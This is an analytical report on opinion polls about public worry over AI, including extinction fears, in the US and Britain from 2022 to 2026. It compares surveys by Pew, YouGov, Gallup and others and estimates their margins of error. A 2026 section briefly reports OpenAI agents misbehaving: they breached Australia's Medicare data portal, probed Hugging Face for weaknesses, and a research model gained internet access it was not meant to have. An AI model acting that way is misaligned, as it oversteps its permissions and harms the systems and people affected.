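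People are much more likely to pick AI from a list than to name it unprompted. Rethink Priorities put a similar open question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9% would name AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list. It suggested that people may not think of AI themselves but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or may leave it out for fear of looking silly.

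The fifth series is the only one that covers beliefs about AI's abilities as well as its dangers. The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 answers and scores across the two waves and found statistically significant changes in nine, after correcting for the number of comparisons. In 2023, people saw AI as more of a threat, attributed more mental ability to existing AI, particularly analytical thinking, and reported more exposure to stories about AI.

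Belief in AI's abilities and a sense of threat rose together, as the claim about perceived progress predicts. But averages for the whole sample can't show whether the same people became both more impressed and more afraid. Pauketat and colleagues also advise caution about trends drawn from two waves. Another burst of publicity came between the waves, in June 2022, when a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

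### The delay after ChatGPT

| Source | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | December 2022: 38% more concerned than excited | July 31–August 6, 2023: 52% | +14 points |
| MITRE, US | November 3–7, 2022: 48% think AI is safe and secure | July 13–17, 2023: 39% | −9 points |
| YouGov, Britain | February 2022: 7% choose AI as a likely cause of extinction | May 31–June 1, 2023: 17% | +10 points |
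| Existential Risk Observatory, US | December 2022: 6.9% name AI unprompted | April 2023: 12.3% | +5.4 points |
| Pauketat and colleagues, US | November–December 2021: perceived threat from AI | April–May 2023: same measure | Significant rise |

Pew's December 2022 poll is the most useful one for timing because ChatGPT was at most a month old. Concern was one point higher than the year before, so ChatGPT's release had no measurable effect on general concern in its first weeks.

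Opinion can move much faster than that. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war from YouGov's list of causes of extinction. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, 61% did. A war in Europe is more alarming than a chatbot, but the rise shows that slow polling or stubborn respondents can't fully explain why a poll result stays flat.

The most likely reason for the delay is that most people had not yet come across ChatGPT. Pew found that even in mid-March 2023, many Americans had not heard of it and few had used it. If perceived progress jumps when non-specialists notice a release, this jump was spread over the winter, and Pew's December survey captured only the beginning. The flat December result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that perceived progress drives worry, but better evidence against the idea that ChatGPT's launch caused a sudden rise in public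 concern.

General concern therefore rose between a few weeks and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. The other series suggest that fears about AI's larger dangers had grown before the summer. The British figure had risen by the end of May, six months after the launch, and the Observatory's had probably risen by April. None of the five has a reading from January, February or early March, so it isn't clear how much of the change came before GPT-4. If it all came afterwards, Pew's 14-point rise took less than five months.

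It is also unclear whether fear of extinction responded more than general unease. The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned rose by more percentage points than the share of Britons who chose AI in YouGov's poll. But the American share grew by about a third, while the British share more than doubled. The two polls' questions are too different for either comparison to show which fear responded more.

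### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two prominent warnings appeared while concern was rising. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the first on March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people soon signed it, including Elon Musk. An April poll by Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter, and still estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one.

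On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. Within days Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, sought to reassure people that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

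YouGov began its British poll the day after the statement came out. Some people may have chosen AI because they had just read that experts feared it. The reaction to the war in Ukraine shows that answers to this question can change quickly after dramatic news. The 17% could be due to six months of chatbots, two days of headlines, or both.

Pew's 14-point rise is no easier to explain. GPT-4, the letter, the statement and months of people trying chatbots all fell between its two polls, so comparing them can't show how much, if anything, each contributed. A larger sample would measure the rise more precisely but wouldn't separate these effects. Separating the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter would have required a poll in the eight days between them, and isolating the effect of the statement would have required polls in the week before and the week after it. None of the five organisations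 has polls timed this way that asked the same questions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that warnings can raise concern. In its April 2023 study, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans a news article or video, most of them about the dangers of AI or the case for a pause. Average concern about extinction from AI rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But the study had no comparison group, its purpose was easy to guess, and people answered the second set of questions straight afterwards. It shows how a warning can affect people who have just paid attention to it, not how the letter affected a country where many people saw only a headline.

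*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper about how to mobilise the public on AI, argues that there is little strong evidence that the warnings of 2023 increased public concern. British polling supports that view. In May 2023, 17% of Britons told YouGov that they first thought of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% first thought of everyday matters such as jobs. About six months later, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that answers to all the questions in that survey had stayed essentially the same. The first poll probably preceded the extinction statement, which came out on 30 May. If so, the statement had no lasting effect on what people first think of when they think about AI, though it may still have changed how worried they were when pollsters asked about it.

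First-hand use of chatbots is the hardest influence to judge. Young adults took up ChatGPT fastest but worried least in Pew's August survey, where 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of those 65 and older. But MITRE had found younger adults less concerned before ChatGPT existed, so the age gap in August is weak evidence of how using it affected opinion.

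Even with perfectly timed polls, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the warnings, because the warnings were partly reactions to the technology. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and there would have been less reason to write it, and a smaller audience for it, if the model had disappointed. If GPT-4 alarmed experts and the experts then alarmed the public, progress did raise worry, but only because prominent people interpreted it. An equally large advance that no prominent person called dangerous might have raised worry much less.

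## Did worry fall when progress seemed to slow in 2024 and 2025?

Fewer Americans worried about extinction from AI in late 2024, when progress seemed to slow, than in the spring of 2023. But the decline appears to have begun about a year before the press reported a slowdown, and on other poll questions, worry held steady or rose over much of the same period. No comparable question shows a fall in worry after the release of GPT-5.

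Concern that AI would end the human race reached its low point a few weeks into the lull. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 adult citizens between November 27 and December 3, 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, down from 46% in April 2023. General unease fell almost as much in the annual surveys that Bentley University runs with Gallup. Bentley-Gallup (2023) surveyed 5,458 adults in May 2023 and found that 40% thought AI did more harm than good. The share was 31% in both 2024 and 2025.

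Concern barely changed in Pew's polls. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists 52% of adults as more concerned than excited in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 people for the 2024 reading, so a fall as large as Gallup's would have been obvious.

Worry rose between 2023 and 2024 when Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worry about AI in their daily lives. In April 2023, 28% worried at least a fair amount. In a poll of 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, about 40% did. Rethink Priorities called the increase modest. It estimated about a 58% chance that a randomly chosen adult from 2024 would be more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change.

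YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (May) | 31% (April–May) | 31% |
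| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% (July–August) | 51% (August) | 50% (June) |
| Rethink Priorities: worry at least a fair amount in daily life | 28% (April) | About 40% (July–September) | No reading |
| YouGov: effects on society will be negative | No reading | 34% (November–December) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August) |

Of the polls in the table, only YouGov's from late 2024 clearly took place during a lull. Pew found about the same level of worry three months before the first lull and four months after it ended, which rules out a lasting fall but not a dip over the winter.

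### Could chance explain the ten-point fall?

The drop in extinction concern from 46% (of 20,810 people) to 36% (of 1,110 people) is the best evidence for the claim, so it matters whether sampling error could have produced it.

The design effect, d, has to come first. It depends on how unequal the weights are. If they average one and have a standard deviation of s, then

d ≈ 1 + s²

For its March 2025 poll, YouGov gives s as 0.921, which makes d about 1.85. With that value, 1,110 weighted respondents are worth about 600 people chosen purely at random. Using the same d for both polls, the margins are

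April 2023: 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810) × √1.85 ≈ 0.9 points

December 2024: 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110) × √1.85 ≈ 3.8 points

Difference: √(0.9² + 3.8²) ≈ 3.9 points

The ten-point fall is about two and a half times its margin of error, and the 95% range for the true fall runs from about 6 to 14 points. If opinion had not changed, sampling error alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million.

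That calculation assumes that the two polls differed only by chance in whom they reached, but they also differed in design. The April poll covered all adults, while the December poll covered only citizens. The April poll had only three questions, and the one about extinction came straight after the one about the pause letter. The later polls were much longer. In March 2025, for example, YouGov asked about 15 other, more ordinary dangers, such as deepfakes and lost privacy, before asking about extinction. Such a list may make extinction seem far-fetched, or it may make people more worried.

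YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which also gave 46%, is a fairer starting point because it was longer and covered only citizens. Its smaller sample raises the margin of error for the difference to 5.7 points, and the fall is still well above that. But YouGov did not ask the 10% who thought AI could not end humanity how concerned they were.

The table below applies the same calculation to other pairs of readings.

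| Comparison | Change (points) | Margin (points) | Were the polls alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 to November 20, 2023 | −3 | 3.1 | Yes, both were one-day polls of adults |
| November 2023 to December 2024 | −7 | 4.8 | No |
| April 7–11, 2023 to December 2024 | −10 | 5.7 | Same population, different questionnaire |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | 5.4 | Yes |
| December 2024 to June 2025 | +7 | 5.5 | Yes |

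The steep part of the fall therefore coincides with a change in YouGov's poll format. That change would have to account for at least six of the ten points for the rest of the fall to be within sampling error. This is possible, but the two April polls also differed in format and showed the same level of concern. The fall is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the calculation suggests. The rise in the first half of 2025 is smaller but easier to trust because YouGov used the same population, panel and weighting method throughout.

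In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 37% of a new sample of 1,132 citizens were concerned, so one unusual sample does not explain the low reading either.

### The fall began too early

If the lull lowered worry, the fall should have come after early November 2024, when the first reports that AI progress was slowing appeared. YouGov has no reading on worry about extinction between November 2023 and the end of November 2024, so its polls can't show when most of the fall happened. Concern had already slipped by November 2023, but only by about the margin of error.

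Gallup's polls show much more clearly when the change happened. The share who saw more harm than good had fallen by nine points by May 6, 2024, six months before the lull, and the samples were too large for sampling error to explain the drop. The share was the same in the 2025 poll, after the lull had begun. Nothing in the series suggests that it fell further over the winter and recovered before Gallup polled again, though that is possible.

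YouGov's question about AI's effects on society gives a little more evidence on 2024. In mid-March, YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) found that 32% of adult citizens expected those effects to be positive. In the December poll, 35% did. The three-point rise is well within the margin of error, so people's feelings about AI had not changed much by the time of the lull.

One set of YouGov figures fits the claim. In August 2024, 34% of American workers said they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 28% during the lull and back up to 35% by June 2025. But only about half of each sample had a job, so the margin of error on such a change is around eight points. YouGov did not include the 28% when it later described this worry as steady, and the questions may not have been identical.

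The claim could survive the timing problem if worry fell because people noticed a slowdown that hardly anyone wrote about. Measured progress did level off in the year after GPT-4, and users might have noticed that chatbots weren't getting better. But no poll from the time asked people how fast AI was moving, so the only evidence that they perceived a slowdown would be the fall in worry that it is supposed to explain.

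The rebound in concern is also hard to explain by perceived progress. Concern about extinction was still 37% in early March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek's R1 received heavy news coverage, so this series shows no sign that R1 alarmed people about AI's power. Concern then rose to 43% by the end of June, although no release that spring had an impact on non-specialists comparable to that of ChatGPT or GPT-4, and GPT-5 was still more than a month away.

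People who answered YouGov's polls that spring did not seem more impressed with AI either. The share who had little or no trust in it to provide accurate information rose from 43% in March to 50% in June. Over the same months, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and loss of face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. Extinction concern looks like one part of a general shift toward more negative views of AI, which included more doubt about whether it worked.

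### Did the novelty wear off?

Fading novelty explains the timing of the fall better than a slowdown in AI does. In the spring of 2023, chatbots were new, a famous letter had just called for a pause, and extinction was in the headlines. Concern measured then would probably have fallen afterwards even if nobody changed their mind about where AI was heading, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. This also fits a decline that was under way by late 2023 and, in Gallup's surveys, complete by May 2024.

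Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, offered a related explanation at the time, saying that concerns about harm had decreased as Americans became more familiar with AI (Gallup, 2024). In YouGov's polls, the share of respondents who ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% in December.

But there is little evidence that knowing about AI makes people less afraid of it. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 31% of the people who knew most about AI thought it did more harm than good, the same as in the whole population. The main difference was that 22% of them thought it did more good than harm, against 13% overall. People who know AI best are more worried than others about extinction. In YouGov's December 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat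 or very often were concerned about it, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Young people use AI more and worry more about extinction of any kind, so age explains part of that gap. The comparisons also don't follow the same people over time, so they can't rule out that people become calmer as they get used to a chatbot, even if they remain more worried than people who have never tried one. But worry did not keep falling after 2024, even though familiarity kept growing.

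Familiarity with AI is also different from fading novelty. A person can learn a great deal about AI while thinking less and less often about human extinction. Thinking about it less often, rather than greater knowledge, could have lowered extinction concern in 2023 and 2024, and this explanation is compatible with all the figures on knowledge and use.

Two findings are harder to explain by fading novelty. Rethink Priorities asked about worry in daily life, and its figure went up. If novelty had simply worn off, that figure should have been among the first to fall, because the question comes about as close as any poll's to asking how often people think about AI's dangers. Pew's figure should have drifted down too, unless excitement faded along with concern and left the balance between them unchanged. That is plausible because Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, but Gallup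 also asks people to weigh good against bad, and it recorded a large fall.

Fading novelty better explains why extinction concern was lower in late 2024 than in April 2023. But it can't explain why concern rose again in 2025 either, since nothing about chatbots became new again that spring.

### Extinction concern and general concern

On general questions about AI, worry fell in Gallup's polls, stayed flat in Pew's and rose in Rethink Priorities', so the polls don't divide neatly into extinction questions, on which worry fell, and general ones, on which it didn't.

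The difference is clearer within YouGov's polls, where the population and method stayed the same. Between December 2024 and March 2025, concern about extinction barely changed, rising by one point, while people's general view of AI worsened. The share who expected AI to be bad for society rose from 34% to 40%, and the share who expected it to be bad for their own lives rose from 22% to 28%. The share who described themselves as sceptical about AI's advances rose from 36% to 44%, and support for much more regulation rose from 34% to 41%.

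From December to June, the share expecting bad effects on society grew by 13 points and extinction concern grew by seven. If a sense of rapid progress were behind both increases, extinction concern should have been the one that rose more.

Even knowing that a question uses the word "concerned" doesn't help predict how its answers will change. In December, 46% picked that word from a list of feelings about advances in AI, and in March 47% did, while the same people became gloomier about AI's effects on society. The two polls therefore show either a rise in public worry or almost no change, depending on the question.

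The two kinds of concern can move separately partly because different people hold them. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But the oldest group was more likely to expect AI's effects on society to be negative, at 48% compared with 31% of younger adults in December 2024. Frequent users are also more worried than average about extinction but more optimistic about AI's other effects. In March 2025, 17% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to harm society, compared with 50% of the rest.

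A change in one age group's views can move one measure of concern but not another, or be offset by other groups so that the total stays flat. Young adults became more negative about AI in 2025. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. Since the figure for all adults stayed at 31%, older people must have become slightly less negative. YouGov recorded a larger rise in the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to be bad for society, from 26% in March 2025 to 44% in early August. Each poll included fewer than 300 people in this age group, but the 18-point rise is well outside its margin of error of about ten points.

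This happened before anyone was writing about disappointment with GPT-5. It also happened in the age group that uses AI most, which is further evidence against the idea that people worry less as they get used to AI.

### The months after GPT-5

The lull after GPT-5 should have been the easier of the two to detect, because ordinary users noticed it. Pollsters asked many questions about AI that autumn, but there is no YouGov reading on the standard extinction question from those months.

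The first relevant poll, which YouGov ran from August 8 to 11, 2025, began one day after GPT-5's release. In it, 45% of respondents expected AI's effects on society to be negative, two points fewer than in late June. That change is within the margin of error, and most of the articles about a stall had not yet appeared, so the poll is more useful as a baseline for the lull than as a test of whether it reduced worry.

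The share expecting positive effects rose from 26% to 32%, but that rise can't show the effect of one product launch, because the figure had changed at least as much between earlier polls. It had risen from 30% in March to 36% in April, when YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) surveyed 1,100 citizens, and had then fallen to 26% by June.

A few days later, between August 14 and 16, YouGov asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). This figure isn't comparable with the 43% who were concerned in June, because someone who is quite worried about AI but more worried about war, the climate and disease would leave it off a list of three. YouGov asks the same question in Britain, where 17% chose AI in 2023, but a British result can't show whether American opinion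 has changed.

In late October, when the press was asking whether AI had hit a wall, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked Americans how likely it was that AI "will destroy humanity". Twenty percent said very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. That was higher than in April 2023, when YouGov found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

The nine-point difference isn't reliable evidence of a rise, because the October poll offered no "not sure" option. In March 2025, 37% were concerned about extinction and 15% were unsure how concerned they were. If YouGov had left out the "not sure" option and those people had divided like everyone else, the 37% would have become 44% without anyone changing their opinion. The October respondents also tended to agree with whatever prediction they read. The poll shows that fear of AI had not collapsed during the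 lull, but it can't show whether that fear had risen or fallen since the summer.

Questions about work allow a proper comparison because YouGov, in polls with The Economist, asked them both during the lull, in September 2025, and after it, between February 13 and 16, 2026. The polls asked whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs and whether it would help or hurt the economy. In February, 63% expected fewer jobs and 45% expected a mostly negative effect on the economy, and neither result had changed significantly since September (YouGov, 2026). If the lull had reduced worry, these figures should have risen once it ended and the alarm of early February began. But job fears may not depend much on the pace of progress, since someone can expect AI to destroy jobs without thinking that it is improving quickly.

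The next poll to ask the original extinction question was YouGov's *AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,099 citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026. It found 45% concerned, two points more than in June 2025 and almost the same as in April 2023. That rules out a lasting fall, but worry could have dropped in the autumn and recovered in the new year, since the poll came four months after the lull ended.

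The same poll suggests that Americans had lowered their expectations of AI. The share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54%, a change slightly larger than its margin of error. The share who expected AI to be better than professionals at creating software within a decade fell from 44% in August 2025 to 37% in the spring of 2026. For translation, it fell from 57% to 45%. Meanwhile, the share who thought AI already beat professionals rose by about five points for both tasks. People seem to have thought that AI had improved but would improve less in the future. Some of the change may be due to question order, because YouGov asked about the future first in August and about the present first in the spring.

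Extinction concern was eight points higher in the spring of 2026 than in March 2025, a period that included the clearest lull on record. If expectations did cool, concern rose when it should have fallen with them. The averages can't show whether the people who became more worried were the same ones who expected less of AI.

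## What happened to public worry in 2026, as AI advanced quickly?

Americans were more worried about AI in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier on some repeated poll questions, but mostly their worry only returned to its 2023 level. The main exception was expectations of job losses, which reached new highs. In September, after OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its AI agents and company leaders called for a slowdown, majorities in several polls saw AI as a possible threat to humanity. Most of those polls used new questions, so they can't show how much worry had risen.

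### February to July

The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran the most sensitive test of the first half of the year, because it questioned largely the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times. Much of the sampling error in a change cancels out when the same people answer twice, because a panel that happens to include too many pessimists includes them both times. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the margin for the change is

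√(m₁² + m₂² − 2r·m₁·m₂)

For separate samples r is zero, which gives the simpler formula for comparing two polls.

The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next 10 years was 42% in the first round and 39% in the second. Among those who took part in both, the 95% range for the change is from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3, so pessimism very probably did not rise much, even though AI was advancing quickly.

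These respondents did change their minds. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Many also changed their answer about AI's impact on the country (the correlation between their two answers was only 0.64), but those changes roughly cancelled out.

Many respondents may not have noticed the year's advances. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The flat result is therefore only moderate evidence against the claim that perceived progress drives worry. Annenberg also has no data from before February, so its starting figure may already include some of the alarm that spread that month.

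In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise came from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. But among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 54% to 62%. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose by 10 points, and so did the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests.

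Quinnipiac's two polls were 11 months apart, so the rise could have come before, during or after the lull that followed GPT-5. YouGov's more frequent polls suggest that most of it came before GPT-5's release, and well before the advances of 2026, assuming opinion shifted at the same time in both companies' polls. The share of YouGov's respondents expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 41% in April 2025 to 47% that June. It was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked again between March 31 and April 2, 2026.

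In that poll, 45% were concerned about extinction, about the same share as in June 2025. The share who wanted AI to be much more regulated had risen more clearly, from 41% in March 2025 to 48%.

Gallup recorded a larger change in its annual survey with Bentley University, which Semafor reported on July 29. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose to 39% after two years at 31%. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Concern grew even though more people considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, 70% compared with 64% in 2024. As with Quinnipiac, the long gap between surveys makes it hard to say when opinion changed.

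Overall concern about AI barely changed in Pew Research Center's polling. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier, based on a survey of 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28. But concern moved in different directions across age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 52% to 47% between 2025 and 2026. The gap between age groups was much wider in 2024, when concern among adults under 30 was 20 points lower than among people aged 65 and over.

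### Which questions reached new highs?

The table compares each 2026 reading with the highest earlier reading on the same question.

| Question | Highest earlier reading | 2026 | New high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 45% (March–April) | No |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% (2023) | 52% (June) | Equal |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 39% | No |
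| YouGov: effects on society will be negative | 47% (June 2025) | 46% (March–April) | No |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) | Yes, but only three readings |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of jobs | 75% (2023 and 2024) | 79% | Yes |
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% (June) | Yes, but only two readings |
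| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) | Yes, but only two readings |
| Quinnipiac: workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May 2023) | 30% (March) | Yes, but only three readings |

Three pollsters found more people expecting AI to cut jobs, the best-supported change of the year. Polls disagree on whether workers also became more afraid for their own jobs, and many people seem to expect the losses to fall on others. Quinnipiac found an increase in that fear, but in YouGov's spring poll 36% were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI, almost the same as in 2023 and 2025.

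By the summer of 2026, concern had not clearly risen above its 2023 level on any poll question about AI's overall effects or extinction that was also asked in 2023. This doesn't fit well with the idea that worry follows how capable AI is. By METR's measure, the best public model of November 2025 could handle tasks more than 50 times as long as GPT-4 could, and the models of 2026 were better still. Yet Americans were about as worried about extinction in the spring of 2026 as they had been just after GPT-4's release, even though the share who were concerned, 45%, had plenty of room to rise.

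### Agents, a pause and calls for a slowdown

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs and using websites. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Some became known only months later. In June an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

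On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). The company also stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

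The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) lists the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among those who had called for slower development of advanced AI by mid-September. President Trump dismissed their fears about human survival. That same day, the newspaper ran a story about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack.

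| 2026 | Perceived progress | Incidents and warnings | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April | Alarm over new models and METR's graph | No major warning on this scale | Annenberg, Quinnipiac, YouGov |
| May–July | Steady stream of new results | Most of the OpenAI incidents take place | Annenberg, Pew; Gallup publishes its survey |
| August | No separate jump | OpenAI announces its first pause | None of those discussed here |
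| September | No separate jump | Leaders call for a slowdown; OpenAI pauses again | Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Quinnipiac |
| October–November | Famous mathematical problems solved | OpenAI discloses more incidents | AP-NORC, published October 8 |

The September polls therefore came about seven months after the year's first jump, days after the warnings, and before AI settled the famous mathematical problems. However, AI was improving all year, and an agent that breaks into a computer system shows ability as well as danger. News of such an incident could raise both perceived progress and fear, even for someone who never reads about new models.

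### The polls of September and October

Politico published the first of these polls on September 16. Public First, a London polling firm, had interviewed 2,064 American adults online over the previous three days. 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams combined the three groups in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But two-fifths of that 63% called the risk moderate, which is different from being afraid of it.

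The Politico question has no earlier reading to compare with. Differently worded questions had already produced majorities, even when the press was full of talk about a stall in AI progress. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The two polls' answer scales are too different for the ten-point gap to count as a rise.

Quinnipiac University reported on September 30 that an even higher share, 73%, were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure of 45% for concern about extinction, but the wording alone could explain much of the gap. A threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, and "future" and "potentially" weaken it further. Undecided respondents also affect the comparison. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.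 If 15% of YouGov's were unsure, as in March 2025, leaving them out would raise its figure to 53%.

Quinnipiac found much less alarm when it repeated an earlier question. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, and 34% expected more good both times. Opinion had not measurably changed after six months of rapid progress, incidents and warnings. Fear of catastrophe may still have risen, because people can become more afraid of a future disaster without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

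Answers about what to do also depended on the options each poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% preferred to slow down and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. Some who backed a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

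YouGov's polls are better evidence that worry about catastrophe did rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about it in September. These figures allow a rough estimate for the country. Suppose that each group makes up about 30% of adults. For the national figure to be no higher than the spring's 45%, the share concerned among everyone else would have to be 34% or less:

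0.30 × 61 + 0.30 × 44 + 0.40 × 34 ≈ 45

That would make moderates and people without a clear ideology much less worried than conservatives, which is possible but unlikely. Concern about extinction had therefore probably risen since the spring and may have passed its 2023 peak. The estimate is too rough to show by how much.

Other YouGov results from that month also suggest that worry was rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll conducted with The Economist between September 18 and 21. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its survey to a series of warnings that week. The British result makes it harder to explain the September rise by American party politics alone. But it can't show that Britons had become more afraid of a catastrophe, because worry about AI's impact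 is broader than worry about extinction.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the last of these polls, by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. YouGov (2026) had asked 1,559 citizens a similar question between July 25 and 27, before the pause and the leaders' calls, and 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, so the 64% may not have been a reaction to September's events. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, cites a Fox News poll from January in which 59% said much the same.

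The three pollsters worded their questions differently, so their results can't show a precise trend, but they make a surge of discontent with AI's pace in September unlikely. The polls are also an imperfect measure of perceived progress, because "too fast" is partly a judgment about what is desirable. Someone who believes AI has slowed down may still think it is moving too fast for schools, employers or the law to keep up.

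### What people said they feared

Most of the fears people reported were about ordinary life. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas over the next decade, covering some areas in the spring and others in the summer. Respondents were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected harm, followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm, by 57% to 16%.

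Voters in a Fox News poll that April had similar priorities, with 63% saying AI hurt privacy and 56% saying it hurt job creation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). On people's daily lives, "hurts" led "helps" by only five points. YouGov found the same order when it asked about technology in general in February and March: 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, roughly twice the share who feared that a technology would end the human race.

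Lists like these include only the concerns the pollster chose. None of Annenberg's 13 areas was about extinction or losing control of AI, so its ranking can't show how those fears compare with fears about privacy. Open interviews avoid that problem by letting people raise their own concerns. In May, YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to people in Britain about AI, and 32% raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud, scams and deepfakes.

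People also distrusted the companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May poll of 2,064 adults, found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, about half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

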